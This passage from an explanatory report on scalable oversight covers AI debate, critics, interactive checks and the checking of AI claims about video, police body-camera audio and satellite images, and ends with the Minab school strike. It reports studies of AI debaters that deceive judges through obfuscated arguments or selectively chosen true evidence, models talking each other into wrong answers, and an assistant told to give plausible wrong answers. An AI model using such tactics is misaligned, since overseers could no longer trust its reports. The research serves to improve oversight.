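| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
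| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance. The Qwen3.5-122B gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. For the three pairs that benefited, the critic cut the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judges rejected almost no additional correct solutions. The critic gave the judges something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails.

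Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held for the two critic-judge pairs that didn't benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer can measure both conditions before relying on a critic. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one critique may be enough.

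A critic that has read all of a long input will usually know more than a judge who has not. It is harder to ensure that the judge can check the critic's objections, because the judge can check an objection only if the critic points to a passage that settles it.

### Evidence that is too spread out to quote

In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges saw about 970 characters of each story on average, or a third of a contract page. This was enough even though the researchers had excluded questions that raters thought a sentence or two could settle. But the stories were short, and Khan and colleagues consider it an open question whether debate works when there is much more evidence.

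A claim such as "the buyer's main risks are late delivery and currency losses" is hard to settle by quoting clauses. Each side could fill its share of the debate with real clauses, and the judge would not know how typical they were. For arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can limit its attacks to pieces where that confidence is overstated. They add that this needs testing, because people often judge such arguments badly.

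A dishonest debater can also build an argument so long that the flaw is hard to locate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020. The problem would defeat the page-splitting method for totals, because an opponent may know that $4.1 million is wrong, perhaps from a bank statement, without knowing which pages contain the error. The opponent would then have to guess at each split, and could easily lead the judge to a page with no mistake.

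### Debaters who miss the same thing

The 4% in the steel-bracket example is based on an opponent that misses one exception in ten, but similar models often make the same mistakes. If the opponent misses 60% of the exceptions that the first model missed, as in the earlier example of two checkers, its silence lowers the chance of an exception only from 30% to about 20%.

Two models may also talk each other into the same wrong answer, leaving the judge no dispute to examine. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this an agreement trap in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. It is a risk of their method, which lets models change sides after reading each other's arguments and asks them to narrow their dispute to its central point. On expert-level questions with no hidden passage, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, compared with 49.2% when each model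 had to defend its first answer. The method assumes that the models are trying to be accurate. An overseer who suspects otherwise has more reason to make one model always argue against the other.

### Assigning a model to the wrong answer

Consultancy looks worse in most experiments than it would in use, because a consultant that can choose its answer is usually right. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose, it chose the right answer to 88% of the hidden-article questions, and judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. In the matching debates, one model chose its answer and an opponent had to argue for the other. Judges rejected many more of the wrong choices than they did with consultancy, but also more of the right ones.

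On hidden-article questions, judges were more accurate overall with consultancy than with debate. This is weak evidence that consultancy works as a check, because a judge could have been right 88% of the time by accepting everything the consultant said. Debate is worth the extra resources when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

Assigned roles can also make debate look safer than it is, because models trained to be honest may argue badly for answers they would not otherwise give. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants assigned the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, and judges also trusted it less than the humans when it was right. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with a model that had become good at deception through training.

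### Accurate evidence chosen to mislead

An opponent has reason to expose a misleading quotation only if doing so could change the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies what a debater can do beyond winning. There are usually several accurate ways to win, and a debater can choose among them to influence what the judge believes about something else. For example, a model arguing correctly that a buyer may terminate a contract could pick the true passages that make the supplier look least reliable, and so affect a later decision about whom to hire.

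Their mathematical analysis uses a form of debate in which one side reports a series of probabilities and the other can challenge any that are too far off. The reporting side can shift every number slightly in the same direction without giving its opponent a winning challenge. The verdict stays correct, but the information the numbers carry about an unrelated question can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose looking for small errors that persist across several rounds, which limits this strategy but gives the judge more work. This check would not work against a debater who argues in ordinary language and presents only the true passages that favor one side.

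### When the person carries out a check wrongly

Judges make mistakes even when the evidence is in front of them. In 38% of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes such mistakes in a mathematical account of a person questioning one model. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. The person has no opposing debater to point out false claims in this setting, so they must catch them through their own checks.

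In each round, the person asks for a detail, the model supplies it and the person checks it. One failed check is enough to reject the claim. Two error rates determine how much a passed check is worth:

- The false-pass rate, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly.
- The execution error rate, 1 − c, is the highest chance that the person carries out the check wrongly.

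In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong. It therefore passes one round with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), and n rounds with probability at most (1 − c(1 − q))ⁿ. True claims can also fail. If the model gives an adequate answer with probability at least a, a true claim passes n rounds with probability at least (ac)ⁿ.

Suppose that a correctly done check exposes a false claim half of the time (q = 0.5), that the person makes a mistake in 5% of checks (c = 0.95), and that the model answers adequately 99% of the time (a = 0.99). A false claim then passes each round with probability at most 1 − 0.95 × 0.5, or 52.5%. The last column uses Bayes' rule to show how confident the person can be in a claim that has passed every round so far, if half of all claims are true.

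| Rounds | False claims that pass, at most | True claims rejected, at most | Confidence after passing, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 6% | 64% |
| 2 | 28% | 12% | 76% |
| 3 | 14% | 17% | 85% |
| 4 | 8% | 22% | 91% |
| 5 | 4% | 26% | 95% |

Zhang and colleagues do not calculate this confidence, which depends on the starting share of true claims. Under their rule, the person accepts a claim once the worst-case chance of a false one getting this far drops below a chosen limit. With a limit of 5%, the person accepts after the fifth round, but by then may have rejected a quarter of the true claims. Someone who makes a mistake in only 1% of checks would reject at most 10% of true claims.

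The false-pass rate has to hold however the model answers, and a person who only asks follow-up questions about those answers can't be sure that it does. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing follow-up questions with checks that the person draws at random. If half of the questions in the example were random and only those could be relied on to catch anything, q would rise to 0.75, and the person would need 12 rounds instead of five.

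Many small checks don't help when each is very weak. In the running example, someone checks a conference schedule for clashes by drawing requirements at random from a list. If there are 40 requirements and the schedule breaks one, each draw has a 1 in 40 chance of finding it. Because the same requirement can come up repeatedly, even a person who never makes mistakes would need 119 draws to bring the chance of missing it below the 5% limit, while going through the list once takes only 40 checks. Random checks for one bad clause in a long contract have the same weakness.

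Small checks do better when each has a good chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking the product of two large tables of numbers. Redoing the whole multiplication correctly would expose any error, but they assume a person does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product could pass 6.2% of the time. Five quick randomised tests, each of which catches a wrong product at least half of the time, reduce that to 3.3% for the same total effort and still accept at least 91% of correct products. But if the full multiplication is half as demanding as they assume, a wrong product passes that check only 3.4% of the time, and it accepts more correct products than the five tests do. They tried the question-and-answer procedure only with a second model in the person's role, so the human error rates here are assumptions.

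## Checking claims about video and audio recordings

Playing a recording takes time, and the model that reports on it may not have processed all of it. Many systems sample still frames from a video at intervals and transcribe the speech.

Suppose the software takes 12 evenly spaced frames from a ten-minute video, or one every 50 seconds. An event that lasts five seconds has a 10% chance of appearing in one of them. With 64 frames, the chance rises to 53%. For a weekend of warehouse video, one frame a minute gives 2,880 frames, but a person who crosses the view in ten seconds has only a one-in-six chance of appearing in any of them. A model's report that nobody entered is therefore based on the sampled frames and is weak evidence about the time between them. Before accepting the report, an overseer needs to know the sampling interval, just as someone checking a claim that a contract lacks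 a clause needs to know which pages the model covered.

A transcript makes speech searchable, so a program can check quotations against it. But it can contain misheard words, and it leaves out anything that isn't spoken.

### An assistant that started to give wrong answers

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) measured how people answer questions about video when they can ask an AI system instead of watching. The 917 participants gave 8,253 answers to questions about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible, over three rounds that each had three questions and three news clips. Some participants had only the clips, while others also had an assistant based on Gemini 3 Flash that had processed the same clips. For some people with the assistant, the researchers told it to give plausible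 but wrong answers in the last round, and more than 90% of the answers it gave them in that round were wrong.

The researchers counted a passage as watched if the person viewed more than half of the segment that contained the answer. The table shows accuracy for the longer clips, partly calculated from the differences that Møller and colleagues report.

| Help available | Watched the relevant segment | Did not watch it |
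|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 86% | 50% |
| Helpful assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Deceptive assistant | 81% | 17% |

People who had not watched the segment did far worse with the deceptive assistant than similar people did with no assistant. On clips of about a minute or less, it lowered accuracy by 9 points among people who had watched the segment and by 29 points among those who had not. In the deceptive round, 60% of the answers about longer clips came from people who had not watched the segment, so overall accuracy was about 43%.

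Confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 in every group, and people who skipped the segment were only slightly less confident than those who watched it. A few people seemed to become suspicious of the deceptive assistant. People asked the assistant and then watched the segment for 14% to 16% of answers when it was deceptive, compared with 8% to 10% when it was helpful.

People chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more careful in other ways, in which case the gap between the columns overstates the effect of watching. The assistant had also earned trust by being right for two rounds, as a good model would in practice.

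The longest clip ran for 3 minutes and 37 seconds, and the three long clips on a topic together took less than ten minutes to play. Each round allowed 15 minutes, so participants could have watched everything. In the deceptive round, participants still skipped the relevant segment for 45% of the questions about short clips and 60% of those about long ones. They would probably skip more of an eight-hour recording.

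### Timestamps and how to score them

If a claim comes with a timestamp, the overseer may have to watch only a few seconds of the recording. Speech-recognition software can record when each word was spoken, so a quotation from the transcript can include a time. For video, software can number the frames or label them with times, and the model then gives a frame number or a start and end time. Temporal grounding is the task of finding the interval that matches a description. A model can also mark a region within a frame, usually with the coordinates of a box.

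The usual score for an interval is intersection over union, which is the time that the model's interval and the correct one share, divided by the total time that the two cover. It is 0 if they don't overlap and 1 if they match exactly. Suppose a man enters the warehouse at 12:10 (12 minutes and 10 seconds into the recording) and leaves at 12:30.

| Model's pointer | Time in common | Total time covered | Score | Share of the event shown |
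|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:20 to 12:50 | 10 seconds | 40 seconds | 0.25 | 50% |
| 12:00 to 13:00 | 20 seconds | 60 seconds | 0.33 | 100% |
| 12:10 to 12:20 | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 0.50 | 50% |

If a test counts a pointer as correct when it scores 0.5 or higher, only the last one passes. But the pointer to 12:00–13:00 is the most useful to an overseer, because it shows the whole event in one minute. If the man picks up a box at 12:25, the pointer that passes ends too early to show it. A test meant for overseers should therefore report how much of the event the pointer shows and how long it takes to watch.

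Boxes are scored the same way, using areas instead of times. For example, the correct box might be 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the model's box the same size but 50 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 10,000 pixels and together cover 30,000, so the score is 0.33.

Separate scores for answers and pointers don't show how often a model gets both right. If it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and points to the right moment for 50, it could have done both for anywhere from 30 to 50 questions. An overseer can correct a wrong answer by playing the moment the model points to, as long as the pointer is right. If the pointer is wrong, the overseer has to keep searching or trust the model, even when the answer is right.

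A test on scam videos suggests that correct answers are weak evidence that a model has found the right support. In *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues tested whether models could recognise scam videos on YouTube and identify which of six kinds of scam, or six kinds of ordinary content, each video contained. Qwen3-VL-235B was right about whether a video was a scam 88.1% of the time, but its average F1 score across the twelve categories was only 49.7%. Five other large models scored 67% to 72%. The test measures whether a model understood a video's purpose, which is only indirect evidence of whether it could point to the right moment.

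### ScamCourt

Wang and colleagues also built ScamCourt, a debate system for judging such videos. One debater argues that the video is a scam and the other argues that it isn't. Each makes an opening statement and a rebuttal, citing the title, description, transcript or numbered frames. A program then checks every citation, and a third model reads the marked-up debate and decides. Unlike the judges in the hidden-story experiments, this judge also gets the evidence itself, as twelve frames and the text. Each frame has at most about 147,000 pixels, or 7% as many as a full high-definition image.

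The program checks quotations for exact matches, as in the hidden-story experiments, but it marks a frame citation as verified whenever a frame with that number exists. The check on frames is much weaker because a debater could cite a real frame and describe it wrongly, so the judge has to compare the description with the picture.

Accurate citations can support opposite conclusions. One debate was about a video titled "Is Bitconnect a scam?" The defence cited the title as evidence that the video was an investigation. The prosecution cited the description, which invites viewers to join through the speaker's link, and a frame that promises daily profit. All 12 citations in the debate passed the check, and the judge correctly decided that the video was a scam.

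The researchers tested the system on 1,324 videos, including 543 ordinary videos with features that could make them look like scams, such as a giveaway or an investment tip. The table shows the results for a judge based on Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters.

| Version of the judge | Accuracy | Look-alikes wrongly called scams |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 82.3% | 34.8% |
| Trained on labelled videos, without debates | 92.7% | 7.6% |
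| Trained with debates, decides without one | 93.3% | 6.1% |
| Trained with debates, decides after one | 93.4% | 4.4% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training. Holding a debate before the decision added 0.1 points of accuracy and prevented about nine of the 543 look-alikes from being wrongly flagged as scams. The full system missed 14.7% of the scams, compared with 12.6% for the version trained without debates. With a different base model, it missed fewer. For an overseer who wants to know whether a video is safe, missing a scam is a more serious error than a false alarm. Debate without training lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.2 points in four of the six larger models tested.

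The better evidence for debate comes from a test with misleading arguments. The researchers had GPT-5.5 argue for the wrong verdict using only genuine evidence, then counted how often a judge changed a correct verdict. The judge trained without debates did so 12.9% of the time when given only the misleading side and 3.3% when given both sides. For ScamCourt's judge, the rates were 2.2% and 0.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were misled in under 2% of cases either way, so an opposing argument seems to matter most when the judge is weak. No people acted as judges, and a scam warning that appeared between the twelve frames would have been missing from all the evidence.

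### Police reports written from body-camera audio

Police departments already use AI to write accounts of recordings, with the officer who was there as the overseer. Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon, turns the audio of an incident into a first draft of the police report. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the steps:

1. When the officer stops recording, the software uploads the audio and transcribes it.
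2. The officer chooses the recordings, the type of incident and the length of the draft.
3. The software suggests details that may be missing, and the officer can type or dictate notes.
4. A language model writes the draft from the transcript and notes, leaving marked gaps where it lacks information.
5. The officer fills the gaps, corrects the draft and signs a statement.

Draft One does not analyse the video images. The guide warns that the draft can include only what someone said aloud or what the officer adds, and it advises officers to describe what they see while recording. This gives the model more information, but it also puts the officer's interpretation into the recording. If an officer says "he's reaching for something", a reviewer who checks the report against the transcript will find support for the claim even if the man wasn't reaching for anything.

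In the standard statement, the officer confirms that they have reviewed the report in detail and believe it is "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". The officer must also be willing to testify to its accuracy. The software shows the recording and transcript beside the draft, but the statement doesn't require the officer to play the recording. Officers can copy up to half of a draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before they have to sign.

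An officer who was at the scene can check an AI-drafted police report from memory with little effort, like the readers who judged summaries of novels they had already read. But reading the draft can change what the officer remembers. In *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2024) argues that officers should record what they remember before they see any other evidence. Otherwise, what looks to a court like the officer's independent account may be only a summary of the recording.

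Some users can't check the recording. According to the March 2026 edition of the guide, Axon lets departments create roles that can read transcripts and generate drafts but cannot play the recordings. This is the default for a new role.

### A frog, a knife and planted squirrels

During a software trial in Heber City, Utah, an AI-drafted police report stated that an officer had turned into a frog. *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background, according to the sergeant quoted in HR Grapevine's *Police dept suffers bizarre reporting error after AI turns officer into frog*. The department was trying both Draft One and a rival, Code Four, and the sergeant didn't say which one was responsible when he explained the error. Checking quotations against the recording would not necessarily have caught the mistake, because the film's words were in the audio. The officer could easily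 see that the claim was false, but a threat from a crime drama might have looked like part of the incident.

Police officers can miss plausible errors in reports. *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, describes experiments at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced officers corrected prewritten reports. Researchers had added invented facts, left out details and put events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of these errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The memo does not give the share of errors they missed, and the officers had no training in editing AI text.

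Draft One has an optional setting that plants errors in the draft to make sure officers read it. One of Axon's examples is a spy network of highly trained squirrels. The officer can't copy the whole draft or submit the report until all the planted errors are gone. Unlike the fake weapons in airport X-rays, these errors look nothing like the ones that matter, so an officer can spot them and still miss a real error like the knife. The memo also doubts that planted errors are a good test, and says researchers need to find out whether they are. Stanley reports that, according to Axon's chief executive, most agencies said they would not use the setting.

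Another optional setting requires officers to change 10% to 40% of the words. Moving or deleting words counts, so an officer could meet the requirement without checking any facts. By default, the software refuses to draft reports about felonies or arrests, but Axon executives quoted by Stanley said that agencies were rapidly turning these limits off. Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025) covers an investigation by the magazine *Mother Jones*, which found that many departments trying the tool did not disclose its use.

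### Keeping the first draft

In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported that Draft One did not keep its first drafts. EFF quoted an Axon product manager as saying this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words the model had written. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not list the reports that had started as AI drafts.

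Without the first draft, nobody can tell whether a false sentence came from the model or the officer, or measure how many of the model's errors officers catch. In reply to criticism of Draft One, Axon says that the product has safeguards to make its use visible at every stage and controls that keep officers involved. That addresses whether people know that AI helped with a report, not who wrote each sentence. In a notice, Axon (2025) also says that it compares generated reports with the final versions and stores the results, so it may already have some evidence of how much officers change.

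EFF reports that California has since passed a law, S.B. 524, that requires police to disclose AI use on the report and keep the first draft. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, agencies must also keep a record of later changes. Utah requires a disclaimer and a certification that the author checked the report. Axon announced a setting for December 2025 that saves the original draft but is off by default. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refused to accept any report written with AI.

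It is also unclear whether officers save time once they have checked the draft. A 2024 trial at one department found no reduction in writing time. In a 2025 follow-up, officers and supervisors reported improvements in time and quality, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026), but their impressions are weaker evidence than measured times. Lafayette had worse results with Form One, a different Axon product that fills in forms. One officer wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes because of errors, according to records described in Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). Axon said the department had been testing an early version.

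A department that keeps both versions of each report could measure how well its officers check them. Suppose a reviewer watches the recordings behind 50 randomly chosen reports and finds 40 errors in the first drafts. If the officers had corrected 30 of those errors, they caught 75%. With hour-long recordings, the review would take at least 50 hours, but the reviewer may also find things that the camera filmed and nobody mentioned. According to the memo, police in Boulder, Colorado, tried a monthly audit that compared AI-generated reports with the video.

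## Checking claims about satellite images and sensor data

A person can look at the right spot in a satellite image and still not know whether a model's claim about it is true. The image may take training to read, as radar images do, or it may lack detail. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about 90 pixels when each pixel is 30 centimetres across. In many free satellite images, each pixel is 10 metres across, so the car covers less than a tenth of one pixel and zooming in won't reveal it.

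Sometimes the image doesn't contain the answer. A picture taken in March can't show whether a building was still standing in June, and a sharp picture of a roof may not show who uses the rooms below. An evidence pointer still saves the overseer from searching the archive, and an analyst would need an estimated 85 years to search one day of Maxar's images. But even with the pointer, the overseer may need a newer image, another kind of record or a visit to the site.

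### Invented objects and wrong locations

*RSHallu* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models contradict the satellite and aerial images they describe. Some of its 2,023 questions were misleading, such as asking where the ship is in an image with no ship. Experts in remote sensing (the study of the Earth from aircraft and satellites) scored 300 answers from each of seven models, giving 1 point if an answer fitted the image and 0 if it clearly didn't. Average scores ranged from 36% for LHRS-Bot, a model built for such images, to 69% for mPLUG-Owl3, a general-purpose model.

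The experts gave half a point when an answer didn't fully match the reference answer but the image was too coarse for them to call it wrong. So even experts who had both the image and the reference answer could not settle every claim.

Some errors began when a model misidentified the type of image. One model mistook a black-and-white image for a colour one and then described farmland as ten buildings. Other errors depended on the question, since asking "where is the ship?" implies that there is one. When Zhou and colleagues warned three models that a question might mention things that weren't in the image, the models' scores from an automatic checker rose by 4 to 7 points.

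That checker was a large commercial model. Zhou and colleagues also trained a small one that needs no reference answers. It rated all seven models 6 to 24 points higher than the experts did. For example, it gave LHRS-Bot 56%, compared with the experts' 36%.

*Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called RSHBench, built from 371 image-question pairs. It covers the model's written reasoning as well as its answer, because a model can reach the right answer by describing something that isn't in the image. Three other models judged each response, and the majority decided whether it contained any unsupported statement. The table shows some of the results. GeoZero is a model built for remote sensing, and RADAR is the paper's method for reducing errors.

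| Model | Any unsupported statement | Wrong or invented object | Wrong location |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.4% | 30.2% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 33.4% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.7 | 56.3% | 40.7% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 61.2% | 44.5% | 14.8% |
| GeoZero | 49.9% | 33.4% | 15.9% |
| GeoZero with RADAR | 38.8% | 28.0% | 13.5% |

The figures in the last two columns may be somewhat high, because once the majority had found a response unsupported, one judge's label was enough to count an error there. When two judges gave the same verdict, the third agreed 79% to 93% of the time, depending on which judge was third.

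All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B scored 62% on a set of questions about satellite images, while GPT-4o scored 21% on the same set.

If the image is sharp enough, a person can catch an invented object by looking where the model says it is. This check won't reveal objects that the model missed. In one example from the 2026 paper on faithful reasoning, a model failed to notice cars entering a car park.

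### Tying an answer to a region of the image

A model may go wrong because it never finds the relevant part of a large image, or because it finds the part but can't make out the details. RADAR addresses both problems without further training:

1. A program measures the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the image, while the model considers where the evidence for the question is. It compares this with the attention for a general description of the scene.
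2. If the difference is concentrated in one area, the program crops the image to that area. If it isn't, the model answers from the full image.
3. The program repeats the comparison inside the crop, this time for the details that the question asks about, and may crop again.
4. The model answers from the last crop and from the full image, on which the program has marked where the crop came from.

As the table shows, this cut GeoZero's rate of unsupported responses by about 11 points. Counting remained poor, though accuracy on one set of counting questions rose from 15.7% to 20.5%. Cropping can recover detail lost when a model views a large image at reduced size, but not detail the sensor never recorded.

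The crop can also serve as an evidence pointer. It is probably more faithful than a citation added afterwards, because the model had the crop when it answered. But the model also had the full image, so the crop doesn't prove which part the model relied on.

*Towards Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes RSThinker, a model trained to write image coordinates into each step of its reasoning. It first learned from 384,591 worked examples that GPT-4V wrote using verified boxes around the objects. The researchers then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final output, so a correct count earned the full reward even if the boxes in the reasoning were in the wrong places. An overseer can check a count by looking at each box, which is much quicker than searching the image, but this won't reveal objects that have no box.

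FaithRS, the method in *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, rewards a model's reasoning as well as its answer. A second model, the detector, identifies the type of error, its likely cause and the visual evidence against it. If the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong, the model rewrites only the reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by up to 11.6 points. During training, though, the detector could check against the correct answer, which an overseer looking at a new image doesn't have.

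### Estimating an area from a map

Many claims about satellite images are totals, such as how much forest people cleared in a year. Suppose a model classifies every hectare of a 1,000,000-hectare region and marks 1% as cleared. A simple random sample of 200 hectares would include only about two of the hectares marked as cleared. Map makers therefore use stratified sampling, checking a separate random sample from each class on the map.

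| Class on the map | Area in hectares | Points checked | Points found to be cleared | Estimated cleared area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 9,000 |
| Uncleared | 990,000 | 100 | 2 | 19,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 200 | | 28,800 |

The estimate of cleared land in each class is the area of the class multiplied by the share of its points that turned out to be cleared. The total, 28,800 hectares, is nearly three times the cleared area on the map. Each cleared point in the uncleared class adds 9,900 hectares to the total, while each mistake in the cleared class subtracts only 100.

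The map is right about roughly 98% of the region, and 90% of the land it marks as cleared is cleared, a figure map makers call user's accuracy. But it finds only 9,000 of the estimated 28,800 cleared hectares. Of these measures, only this 31% share, called the producer's accuracy, shows how much cleared land the map misses. Checking land marked as uncleared finds these omissions, much as an elusion test finds relevant documents in a discarded pile.

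The estimate is also very uncertain, because most of it comes from two points. The standard error for a class is A × √(p(1 − p)/(n − 1)), where A is its area, p the share of points found to be cleared and n the number of points. This gives about 300 hectares for the cleared class and 13,900 for the uncleared one. The usual 95% range, about two standard errors either side, would run from 1,500 to 56,000 hectares. The lower end makes no sense, since the cleared class alone contains about 9,000 hectares.

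An exact calculation is better with so few cleared points. It puts the cleared share of the uncleared class between 0.24% and 7.0%, and the total cleared area between roughly 11,000 and 79,000 hectares. So the map's figure is probably too low, but 200 checks are too few to show by how much.

More checks should go to the uncleared class, where nearly all the uncertainty is. If 1,000 checks there found 20 cleared points, the estimate would still be 28,800 hectares, but the range would narrow to about 20,000 to 37,000. Even if the original 100 checks had found no cleared points, they would not have shown that the map was accurate. By the 3/b rule, up to about 3% of the class, or 29,700 hectares, could still be cleared.

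These calculations assume that the person checking each point is right. Someone who mistakes 1% of uncleared points for cleared ones would add almost 10,000 hectares to the estimate, about as much as the model marked as cleared on the whole map. Checkers therefore need better evidence than the model had, such as site visits or sharper images from the same dates.

### Correcting a model's total

Prediction-powered inference is a more general way to combine many labels from a model with a few from people. The items can be hectares, photographs or hours of a sensor log. The model labels all N items, and people label n of them chosen at random. The corrected total is

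Σ f(xᵢ) + (N/n) × Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)),

where f(x) is the model's label for an item and y is the human one. The first sum covers all N items. The second covers only the n items that people labelled, and multiplying it by N/n estimates how far the model's total is off.

Suppose people check 1,000 hectares drawn at random from the whole map and find 20 cleared hectares that the model missed and one that it wrongly marked as cleared. The differences add up to 19, and N/n is 1,000, so the corrected total is 10,000 + 19,000 = 29,000 hectares. The standard error is N × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. It is about 4,500 hectares, so the 95% range is 29,000 plus or minus 8,900 hectares.

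If the sample also contained nine cleared hectares that the model had found, the human labels alone would give the same total, plus or minus 10,400. In that case, adding the model's labels would improve the estimate as much as about 360 extra human checks. The saving is modest because this model misses most of the cleared land, and a more accurate model would save more checks.

The method works even if the model is inaccurate, though a poor model makes the range wider. The human labels have to be accurate, and the sample has to be random. The method corrects only the total and doesn't show which of the other 999,000 hectares the model got wrong. That may be enough for a report on forest loss, but it isn't enough for choosing what to bomb, because the claim about each place has to be right.

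### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of an American air and missile campaign against Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the country's south. Iranian state media said that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, though other counts differ somewhat. A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible. According to Just Security, the inquiry's core finding was that the error was caused by outdated target coding at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

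The school building had once been part of the naval base next door. The Washington Post (2026) and outside experts found from satellite images that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, and that the school had gained separate entrances by early 2016. Images from 2018 show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to a Chinese summary of American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). This evidence was clear enough to raise serious doubts about the target, and it had been available for years.

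The military's main record did not reflect these changes. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report quoted by FlowingData (2026). 凤凰网 reports that American analysts had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database.

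If a model had cited the database entry as evidence that the site was military, the citation would have passed any test of citation correctness, because the entry existed and supported the claim. An overseer could have found the error only by comparing the entry with newer evidence.

People had chances to check the target. Three sources told CNN that the software for developing targets contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Analysts can also compare old and new images of a target, but it is unclear whether anyone requested this for the school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that without such a comparison, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason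 to doubt the target.

Semafor's sources blamed people. Officials quoted by The New York Times (2026) also thought the cause was probably a common kind of human error and unlikely to be new technology. The Times adds that Anthropic's language model Claude doesn't create targets directly, but works with the Maven Smart System and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The timing supports the officials' view, because the record was wrong long before the campaign and a person working from it by hand could have chosen the same coordinates.

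Others think AI made people less likely to notice the error. 凤凰网 summarises September reporting that Pentagon investigators named over-reliance on AI as a cause, alongside flawed intelligence and old images. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. It is unclear how this fits with CNN's account of ignored warnings, which may have been in a different program.

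The pace of the campaign also left less time for checking. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Semafor says Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, and The Decoder says the US military used AI to pick thousands of targets. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, planners had reportedly added hundreds of locations to lists of possible targets in the preceding weeks, although it is unclear whether the school was one of them.

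Even at that volume, checking was probably feasible. If comparing old and new images took half an hour per target, every 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one working day for about 60 analysts. Analysts could also have started much earlier, since the wall had been visible for a decade. Lack of time on the day explains why nobody caught the error at the last step, but not why the record stayed wrong for so long.

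Outdated records are the best-supported cause, because nearly every account includes them. Reliance on AI plausibly contributed too, but the evidence for that is weaker. The two explanations are compatible, and both depend heavily on unnamed officials. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had held off on ordering a standard intelligence review. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, said that the Pentagon's findings were still unpublished in mid-October and that advisers to Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, had told staff to expect no release before the elections of 3 November.

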